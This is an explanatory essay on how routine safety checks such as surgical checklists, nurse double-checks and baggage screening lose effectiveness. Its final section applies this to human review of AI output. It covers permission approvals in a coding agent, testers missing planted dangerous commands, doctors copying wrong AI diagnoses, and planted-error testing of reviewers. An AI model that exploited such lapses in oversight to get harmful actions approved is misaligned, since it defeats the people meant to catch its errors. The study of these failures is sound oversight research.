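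Where the policy required a double-check, nurses who did one made errors about as often as those who did not (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Under the handbook's high dependence, a second nurse would catch 45% of the remaining errors, and the odds ratio would be 0.55 or lower, which is below the whole interval. Either primed checks are close to complete dependence, or a second nurse could not have caught many of the errors, such as a pump set to the wrong speed after the check.

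The study was not randomised, and only 231 of these doses had a missing or incomplete check, so the comparison group was small. It also can't show whether independent checks work, because 36 is far too few.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. These doses had fewer errors than those nurses checked alone (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses who ask for help may have a real doubt, so both people pay attention, whereas a required check may be just one more task. But nurses who ask for an optional check may also be more careful in general. The intervals for required and optional checks also overlap a lot, so the study does not establish that requiring the checks made them less useful.

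Double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average in the study by Westbrook and colleagues, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. At that rate, preventing one error would take about 125 hours of checking, which may be worthwhile for a drug that can kill but is hard to justify for a vitamin.

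Simulations show in more detail how the second person misses an error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that were still correctable when the nurses reached the double-check, and all 29 got through to the patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not recognise the mistake. In the other 15, they did not check that step. A better record of which items the nurses had checked would have revealed only these 15 omissions.

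Hospitals have little evidence on what a truly independent check would achieve. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies it compared did not define independent checking or measure how often nurses did it.

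## What keeps a safeguard working after it becomes routine?

Some required checks keep working for years. Infections in Michigan's intensive care units were still falling long after the catheter programme had become routine. Other checks become a formality, as at the nuclear plants where operators signed for rounds they had not done. Sociologists and safety researchers attribute this to what organisations want from the checks, while psychologists attribute it to what happens to attention when errors are rare.

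### Checks kept for the sake of outsiders

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and procedures) from the work its people do each day. Organisations adopt formal procedures partly because the law, the professions and public opinion regard them as the proper way to operate, and not only to coordinate work, as most theorists at the time assumed. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths because people take a procedure's value for granted whether or not it works. An organisation that follows the myth gains legitimacy, which helps it keep its funding and defend itself against claims of negligence.

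General rules often fit particular jobs badly. An organisation that refused the procedure, or admitted that it doesn't suit the work, would lose support. Instead it officially keeps the procedure and lets staff work as they see fit, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Close inspection would expose the difference, so managers inspect lightly and everyone assumes that their colleagues are doing their jobs. Accreditors and boards also tend to accept credentials at face value. Organisations also replace goals they might miss with goals they can always meet. For example, Meyer and Rowan note that hospitals promise to treat patients, not to cure them. Ontario's hospitals could likewise report that nearly 100% of checklists were completed, whatever happened to their patients.

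The theory describes a gap between procedure and work rather than decay over time. A procedure that a hospital adopts to win a ministry's approval may have little to do with the work from the first day. The work can still be good, because according to Meyer and Rowan, people who keep up appearances also commit themselves to making things work in practice. English intensive care units fit that description. Most did not use the catheter checklist at the bedside, but staff washed their hands and disinfected the skin.

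The theory also implies that the gap should be narrower where outsiders can easily judge results. A single hospital has too few surgical deaths for anyone to judge it by them, but an intensive care unit can count its catheter infections every month. The paper offers hypotheses but no data.

Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental and teaching audits joined financial ones. He argues that auditors often can't assess the work itself, so they assess the organisation's system for controlling it, and organisations respond by producing records that auditors can check. A ministry that collects checklist completion percentages is auditing in this sense, because it verifies that hospitals keep a count.

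*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three criticisms of *The Audit Society*. Critics said the book concentrated on the United Kingdom, lacked a theory of how ritual auditing persists, and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because the outcome of interest has already happened in them. Such cases show that auditing can become a ritual, but not how often it does. This last criticism also applies to much of the argument about box-ticking, which relies on well-known failures.

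### Simple answers to social problems

*Reality check for checklists* (Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2009) disputes press reports that credited Michigan's success to its checklist. Two of its four authors had worked on the programme. It calls the checklist a "McGuffan", Alfred Hitchcock's word for an object that everyone in a film chases but that hardly matters to the story. The checklist supplies only a simple summary of what to do, but according to the passage quoted in Running Hospital's *Checklists ain't all* (2010), safer care also takes measurement with feedback on outcomes and a better culture.

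Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study* repeats an example from Bosk and his co-authors, a 17-year-old girl who died in 2003 after a transplant from a donor with the wrong blood type, although staff had checklists for blood type. Nichols, in *Reality Check for Checklists*, reports their comparison with airports, where both pilots and baggage handlers use checklists, yet luggage still gets lost. Bosk and his co-authors think a hospital is more like the baggage hall, because patients, like suitcases, vary in size and shape, are often in poor condition and pass through many hands.

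One concern is that an organisation becomes complacent when it thinks it has solved a problem, so a checklist could do harm. The surgical trials show no sign of such harm, since deaths fell in all of them, but the staff knew that researchers were watching.

Part of the difficulty may be that some checklist items are hard to confirm. The card in an Airbus A319 cockpit holds 13 checklists with an average of seven tasks, each in three words or fewer, and a pilot can confirm each task at once. Manufacturers test the underlying procedures in flight, and airlines adopt them with minor changes (Clay-Williams and Colligan, 2015, *Back to basics*). A checklist from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for avoiding catheter infections has 18 tasks, including "empower staff", which nobody can confirm at a glance. The surgical checklist has both kinds of item. The sponge count would suit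 a cockpit checklist, but the briefings need some of the teamwork they are supposed to create.

### Paperwork that accumulates

Safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and meetings that organisations keep in the name of safety but that don't make the work safer. Clutter builds up when several procedures require the same thing, when organisations apply a rule for one dangerous job to every job, and when instructions go into more detail than the work needs. The repeated allergy questions in Norwegian operating rooms are a small example of duplication.

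AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes how this happens on building sites. Companies easily added requirements after an accident but struggled to remove them, so a response to one serious event often became a blanket rule that applied even where the risk did not exist. A safety coordinator told the researchers about a generic, outdated policy that was "still there" although it no longer matched what people did. Airline managers had similarly used the checklist as a dumping site.

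Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", the activities whose main purpose is managing safety, from the prevention of injuries. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, and that although it may prevent injuries, that is only part of its purpose. This resembles decoupling, but concerns the safety staff's own work.

If clutter is the problem, removing checks should help. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports a trial that began in 2019 and examined five controls at an Australian water utility. The researchers concluded that the utility should abandon its "Stop Think Act Review" cards, which they called a waste of time, attention and credibility. They advised keeping permits to work, although these were strongly associated with clutter. A single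 utility probably has too few serious accidents to show whether anyone is less safe without the cards.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

When a check almost never finds a problem, people get used to not looking for one. The best evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers search hundreds of pictures for a target, such as a letter T among Ls. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a much larger share of the targets when few pictures contain one.

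*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one. It also reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, whose targets are even rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the prevalence in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

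The rarer a problem is, the less reason a person has to conclude from the same evidence that it is present. Suppose a screener sees a shape that is ten times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in one without. If half of all bags held weapons, the odds that this bag holds one would be 10 to 1, a 91% chance. If one bag in 100 does, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the shape raises them to 10 to 99, a chance of about 9%. A screener who lets the bag through will usually be right, but will miss weapons that the same screener would have caught when weapons were common.

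*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching for rare targets become more reluctant to say they have found one and look at fewer objects before giving up. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of pictures, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

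Running a surgical time out is very different from finding a T, because the team isn't scanning a picture and the errors it checks for can be much rarer than one in ten. The experiments apply most directly to checks that consist of looking at something, as with the pilots who saw a misplaced lever as being in its usual position. They also suggest that a single checklist can contain both items that still work and items that no longer do. At a hospital where antibiotics are often late, the team regularly finds a problem when it asks about them, but hardly ever when it asks about the patient's identity.

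Most remedies for the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, have failed in the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Showing searchers which parts of a picture they had not looked at, making them wait before answering, and splitting each picture in half did not remove the effect. Video recording made people better at finding targets in general, but they still missed more of the rare ones. Adding a second searcher helped in one study and made no difference in another.

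### Planting false threats

Airports try to solve the problem by showing screeners simulated threats. A system called threat image projection adds a pre-recorded image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. TSA, the American airport security agency, describes the system in *Threat Image Projection* as a daily test that keeps officers attentive and lets the agency evaluate each one. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

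Becker and colleagues tested the idea on 102 students. In one session, the students searched 250 pictures, 10% of which contained a T, and got no feedback. In the other, the researchers added 50 pictures with feedback. About half of the students got these as a block in the middle, with a T in half of the pictures. The rest got them scattered through the session, with a T in every one. Both groups found more of the real targets when they had the extra pictures (P < 0.001). False alarms stayed below 2.2%, and students took slightly longer to decide that a picture had no T (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8).

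Later experiments in the same paper tested why the planted pictures helped. When students had to find two kinds of target, the pictures helped most with the kind that the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that students did not inspect more items, but looked more readily at items resembling the planted target. The benefit apparently came from making targets seem common, and feedback alone did not explain it.

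The scattered pictures raised the share of pictures with a target from 10% to 25%, which an airport could hardly match, since it would have to plant a weapon in one bag out of six. The method can also cause false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tested several remedies and found that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these bursts also made people report more targets that weren't there.

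The evidence from working airports is weaker. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of planted threats. They then asked 51 of the airport's screeners to judge 600 of the images. About 34% of planted images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to a bag.

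A screener could therefore raise their score by learning to spot bad images. Real threats are too rare to measure whether planted ones make screeners better at finding them, so the score shows only that people are still looking at the screen. Other precautions also have little evidence behind them. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how their performance changes over time.

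Planted errors suit work with many similar cases and quick feedback. A hospital can't safely write the wrong blood type in a real patient's notes, though it could in a simulated operation. If the laboratory results carry over to surgery, the planted errors would also have to resemble the real ones, so practice at catching wrong-side mistakes would do little to help a team notice late antibiotics.

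### Reviving a tired checklist

Hospitals have mostly tried reminders, training and audits. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign at the University Hospital of Split, in Croatia, which had launched an adapted checklist in April 2023. A year later the director sent a letter stressing that the checklist was mandatory. In August 2024 the organisers met each department's head and head nurse, and in December quality staff reviewed the forms with department heads during the annual audit. The researchers counted the filled-in items on 1,437 checklists from patients' records.

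| Part of the form | Before | After the letter | After the meetings | After the audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole checklist | 78.3% | 86.3% | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Time out | 79.0% | 84.3% | 92.6% | 96.4% |
| Sign out | 70.2% | 75.1% | 81.6% | 87.7% |
| Staff details and signatures | 70.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Krstulović and colleagues conclude that campaigns like theirs can change how surgical teams behave, but they examined forms and did not observe operations. A nurse who filled in every line alone afterwards would have scored 100%. The section on staff details, which a nurse can complete without asking anybody, reached 100% straight after the letter. The hospital's written procedure also made whoever ran the checklist personally accountable for the form under national law, which gave that person a strong reason to leave no blanks. The study had no comparison hospital,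 did not measure patients' outcomes, and took its last sample within five months of the audit. We would expect these results if Power is right about audits, but also if the teams' practice had really improved.

Reported gains from similar projects are even bigger. Krstulović and colleagues cite an Indian hospital where compliance with the sign out rose from 1% to 85% after a series of departmental meetings, although the evaluation covered only 40 operations. In 15 hospitals in Somalia, compliance rose from 37% to 99% after training. Gains this large reflect how little teams were using the checklist before, and they don't show how long the improvement lasts.

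*Quality improvement strategy to enhance compliance* describes how Hospital Moinhos de Vento, in Porto Alegre, Brazil, adapted its checklist, discussed the evidence with surgeons, and trained nurses and gave them more authority to use it. The project tracked its results for 26 months. Compliance with the time out started at 26% and then varied between 60% and 90%. The improvement lasted, but the wide range suggests that it needed constant upkeep.

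New Zealand has tried a version of the checklist that hangs on the operating-room wall, with no paper to fill in, and has a different member of the team lead each pause. In *Using i-PARIHS to assess implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist*, an anaesthetist there said that the anaesthetist now leads the sign in, the surgeon the time out and the nurse the sign out, and that this has made the team more engaged. A New Zealand nurse worried that a student who sees something going wrong won't interrupt a surgeon who is rushing through the list. An American surgeon in the same study had taken over the time out because he felt that only he could make the whole room stop.

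These are opinions, not measurements. But because the paperless design has no form, nobody can tick a box falsely, and a hospital that wants to know whether the pauses happen has to send someone to watch.

### Five features compared across the cases

*Checking In On The Checklist*, from Lifebox, a charity that promotes the surgical checklist, recommends engaging leaders and frontline staff, adapting the list locally and holding people accountable. Much of the advice on checklists is similar, but it usually draws on successful cases. The table compares nine cases, including several failures, on five features that the theories and experiments suggest should matter.

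| Case | Reads a real state, not a statement | Checker can stop the work | Someone else observes use | Few, locally adapted items | Findings go back to staff | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery, Ontario | Some items | On paper | No | Rarely adapted | Hospital totals only | No clear fall in deaths |
| Surgery, Scotland | Some items | On paper | No, staff kept the charts | Adapted | Yes | Deaths stayed below the old trend |
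| Surgery, Addis Ababa | Some items | On paper | Researchers counted forms | Adapted | Unclear | Most forms disappeared within months |
| Intensive care, Michigan | Yes | Yes, with backing | Infections only | Yes | Monthly | Infections kept falling |
| Intensive care, England | Seldom at the bedside | Varied | No | Few items | Varied | Infections fell, but as fast in waiting units |
| Childbirth, India | Some items | No separate checker | Yes, for the research | 28 practices | During coaching | Practices slipped after coaching; harm never fell |
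| Airline cockpits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies by airline | Often | Crews make errors on a small share of items |
| Bedford business jet | Yes | Yes | No | Five lists before takeoff | No | Crew habitually skipped the full control check |
| Reactor rounds, 1992 | Yes | Not applicable | Not until managers compared door records | Too many rounds at one plant | Unclear | False entries at about 30 sites |

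This is a comparison of cases in which nobody assigned the features at random. The ratings are rough judgements made after the outcomes were known, when it is tempting to look for what each failed safeguard lacked. Bedford and the reactor logs are in the table because they failed, and critics found the same sampling problem in Power's book. Each feature also has exceptions.

The Bedford crew and the people who falsified the reactor logs had controls and gauges to check, but didn't look at them. A false or missing check of a physical state can still be exposed later, because a flight recorder or card reader keeps a record that the person being checked didn't write, whereas surgical briefings leave no such record.

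Michigan's nurses could stop the work, unlike the Norwegian nurse who gave up and ticked the box. That power doesn't distinguish Scotland from Ontario, because the WHO design gives the coordinator the same authority everywhere. Either pilot at Bedford could also have refused to take off. Two people who share a habit provide little more protection than one, and nuclear engineers try to estimate this dependence between checkers.

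Outside observation also has a mixed record. Independent nurses watched births in the BetterBirth trial, and staff still did fewer of the checklist's practices once the coaching ended. Scottish staff charted their own use of the checklist, and Michigan's researchers never observed catheter insertions. But infection-control staff from outside the unit counted Michigan's infections, so measuring outcomes independently may serve the same purpose as watching the procedure.

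Addis Ababa is the clearest exception to the advice about local adaptation. Bashford and colleagues explain that staff there moved the equipment checks to the time out because the sign in took place in a small anteroom before anyone had attached the patient to monitors. Staff also added a separate section for specimens and specified who would lead each pause. These changes seemed essential for the whole team to accept the checklist, but most of the forms still disappeared within months. English intensive care units had nearly the same short list as Michigan's, but few consistently used it at the bedside.

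Feedback to staff is the explanation that best fits the cases. Scotland, Michigan and many airlines had it, while the Bedford crew had none and Ontario's teams got little usable feedback. But Scotland and Michigan also had training and committed local leaders, so it is unclear how much the feedback itself helped. The content of the feedback probably matters too. Michigan's staff learned how many of their patients had infections, whereas department heads in Split learned how many boxes their teams had left blank.

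An organization can also collect good data without sharing the results with its staff. Some business jet crews skipped the control check even though their operators monitored their flights, and the NBAA did not report how many of those operators had shown the crews their own results.

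## Are human reviews of AI output becoming a formality?

An AI-review step requires a person to examine and approve an AI system's output before anyone uses it. Like a second nurse checking a child's medicine, the reviewer is given an answer that is usually right and has to notice when it isn't. In studies from 2025 and 2026, testers approved most of the dangerous commands that researchers planted, while doctors rejected many wrong diagnoses but still did worse with faulty advice than with sound advice.

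### What the rules require

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* tells providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

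Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. It comes close only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

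None of this applies yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Regulators also have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance* describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the overseers are effective. A regulator that chose checklists would again be collecting records of compliance, this time about the reviewers.

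The Act exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. Armed forces have their own, looser rules. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. Both phrases are about weapons, so neither clearly covers a planning document, and neither explains how a reviewer should examine one.

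A staff officer might have to approve an AI-drafted proposal for carrying out a mission before it goes to the commander. The draft sends a battalion over a bridge at night, with a timetable and a fuel estimate, and assumes that the enemy will hold its reserves back. The officer can look up the bridge's weight limit and recalculate the fuel, but has no such way to check the assumption about the enemy. The last 50 drafts were fine, and the briefing starts in 20 minutes. The officer's signature will look the same whether the officer checked the bridge or read only the summary.

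The measurements of how reviewers behave come from software and medicine, so they apply to this officer only by analogy.

### Programmers who approve almost everything

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests and takes this as a sign that many people approve them without reading.

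The figure is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 commands are dangerous, and two programmers each approve 97% of the total. One rejects the 10 dangerous commands and 20 harmless ones. The other rejects 30 at random and, on average, catches fewer than one of the dangerous ones.

The same users reject 39% of the longer plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is more telling. Often this may be because they wanted something different, but they must be reading at least some of the plans. Many users have also arranged to see fewer permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, so those users are openly skipping the checks rather than ticking a box.

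Anthropic also tested reviewers' attention directly. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, which the company was promoting as a replacement for these requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

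Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like decay within hours, as with the reactor operators who did the first round of a shift carefully and the second less carefully. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. The testers were also in a test environment, where a mistake had no consequences for them.

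In Anthropic's counts, the human check also added little to the automatic one. Testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. They did worse on the commands that the classifier also missed, so the two checks were not independent. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

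### When the volume outgrows the reviewers

Software teams usually submit each change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal in April 2026, by which time about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

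The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed near 50%. Taken alone, these percentages suggest that reviewers stopped caring. But the number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, so the same figures look different as counts:

| Pull requests | For every 100 before the mandate | In April 2026 |
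| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 310 |
| A human wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 155 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before. The number of reviewers had grown by half, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. Careful review did not shrink, but nearly all the extra pull requests were approved without comment, reviewed only by automated tools, or not reviewed at all. This looks more like the nuclear plant where the rounds did not fit into the shift than like a habit that faded. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading, so comment counts are an imperfect measure of attention.

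Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because these measures miss many defects. If the lost reviews had no value, they were redundant, as the catheter checklist was for most English intensive care units.

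Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests (proposed code changes) made by a person working with AI were closed without explicit review. Oddly, contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

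These results are compatible, since people may skip many changes and argue longer over those they do read. Much of the neglect may also come from a few prolific contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied open-source projects for AI research and found that the review rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for other changes, where it stayed at about 80%. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The review rate for "fleet operators" was below 30%, but it was already only about 50% for the same category in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

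### Doctors with faulty advice

Medical cases have known diagnoses, so researchers can count how often a doctor accepts a wrong one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 2025 with ChatGPT's advice available. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of the doctors received advice with errors that the researchers had inserted in three cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large.

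That trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how many of the doctors would have made the same mistakes alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included such a comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 simulated consultations, randomly assigned to come with or without AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. So about 70% of what looks like copying may be ordinary misdiagnosis, and the remaining gap could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

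Overall, the AI's assistance helped doctors in that study. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it. However, the comparison group could not use any other diagnostic aid, and one of the researchers was affiliated with the tool's maker.

How often doctors accept an AI's mistakes can depend heavily on how it presents its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and did not correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed it 25% to 31% of the time when it was wrong. Those who also saw step-by-step reasoning did so 30% of the time, and they were 12.2 points more accurate overall than radiologists without AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2). But radiologists who saw a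 ranked list of five possible diagnoses accepted the top entry 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. Doctors normally work through such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early, so the radiologists may have assumed the AI had already taken that care.

Experience reduces the problem but does not remove it. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

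Reviewers can also do better with help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases, again with errors in three. Half of them saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the researchers had added the errors deliberately, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. Several models may make the same real error, and the light would then turn green for a wrong answer.

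*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors in working clinics copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This counts against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes. The laboratory trials can't settle that either, because the AI advice in them was wrong in up to half of the cases. A deployed tool should be wrong less often, and people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare.

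### Do review rules make matters worse?

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can therefore do harm by legitimising faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. In his account, an agency can justify using a system by pointing to its human reviewer, and then blame that reviewer when something goes wrong.

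Green's first claim fits Anthropic's planted commands well but the radiologists less well, since most of them rejected a bare wrong diagnosis. The second claim, that review rules legitimise bad systems, is harder to test. A rule does this only if the agency would otherwise have rejected or improved the system, and approval rates can't show that. The worry is still plausible, and it resembles Meyer and Rowan's account of procedures that win outside approval whether or not they work.

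There is still a reasonable case for keeping review steps. A check that catches 14% of dangerous commands is better than none, unless people rely on it so heavily that they drop a stronger safeguard. Code review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues. A named reviewer with the authority to refuse can stop unforeseen cases, which automatic filters may handle badly.

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, rather than simply remove the reviewer. They would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the form of oversight they plan, and the public would review that justification. Most review rules require an agency only to appoint a reviewer. Green's main disagreement with them is that he would make the agency demonstrate that the reviewer catches errors.

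### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A signature doesn't show what share of errors a reviewer catches. Measuring that requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and the simplest way to know is to insert errors deliberately, as airports do when they add images of weapons to baggage scans.

To test the staff officer, a colleague could plant an error in each of 20 drafts, such as a bridge too weak for the vehicles or fuel figures that don't add up, and mix them with sound drafts. The colleague would correct any flawed drafts the officer approves before they reach the commander. If the officer catches 14 of the 20, the rate is 70%, but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 88%. An officer whose true rate was 46% would catch 14 or more about one time in 40, and one whose true rate was 88% would catch 14 or fewer about as rarely. This result rules out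 an officer who catches almost nothing, but it doesn't show whether the officer misses half the errors or an eighth.

With 100 planted errors and 70 catches, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%. Detecting decay takes even more planted errors, because it means comparing two uncertain figures. If the officer caught 14 of 20 in spring and 10 of 20 in autumn, chance could easily explain the fall.

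The officer's decisions on the sound drafts matter too, because an officer who rejected everything would catch all 20 errors. The planted errors have to be realistic, as at airports. If one draft in five contains an error, the officer will probably look harder than usual, so the measured catch rate is likely to be higher than the everyday rate.

### Where the comparison with checklists breaks down

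Some of the same problems weaken both checklists and reviews of AI output. Errors are rare, the work arrives faster than anyone can examine it, and usually only the person who signs knows how carefully they checked. But volume is a bigger problem for AI review. An organisation with an AI system can easily produce three times as many drafts for the same reviewers, whereas a hospital does not perform three times as many operations because its forms are quicker to complete.

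The reviewer's task is also less well defined. A checklist specifies what might be wrong, and most of its items, such as the sponge count, have a known right answer. An AI-drafted plan can be wrong in ways nobody has listed, and often there is no right answer to compare it to. Two experienced officers may disagree about the river crossing, so a reviewer who rejects the plan hasn't necessarily caught an error, and one who approves it hasn't necessarily missed one. The outcome is also a poor guide, since a good plan can fail and a bad one can succeed because the enemy blundered.

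The surgical briefing has the same difficulty. A partial remedy, based on independent verification, would be for the officer to write down the main risks and a preferred option before opening the AI's draft. The headquarters could then record how often the draft changed the officer's mind, and whether the officer ever changed the draft. This would show whether the officer brings a separate judgement to the plan, but not whether that judgement is sound.

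Planted errors test only the parts of a plan that somebody can look up. An officer could catch all 20 planted errors in bridge limits and fuel totals and still approve every plan that misjudges the enemy.
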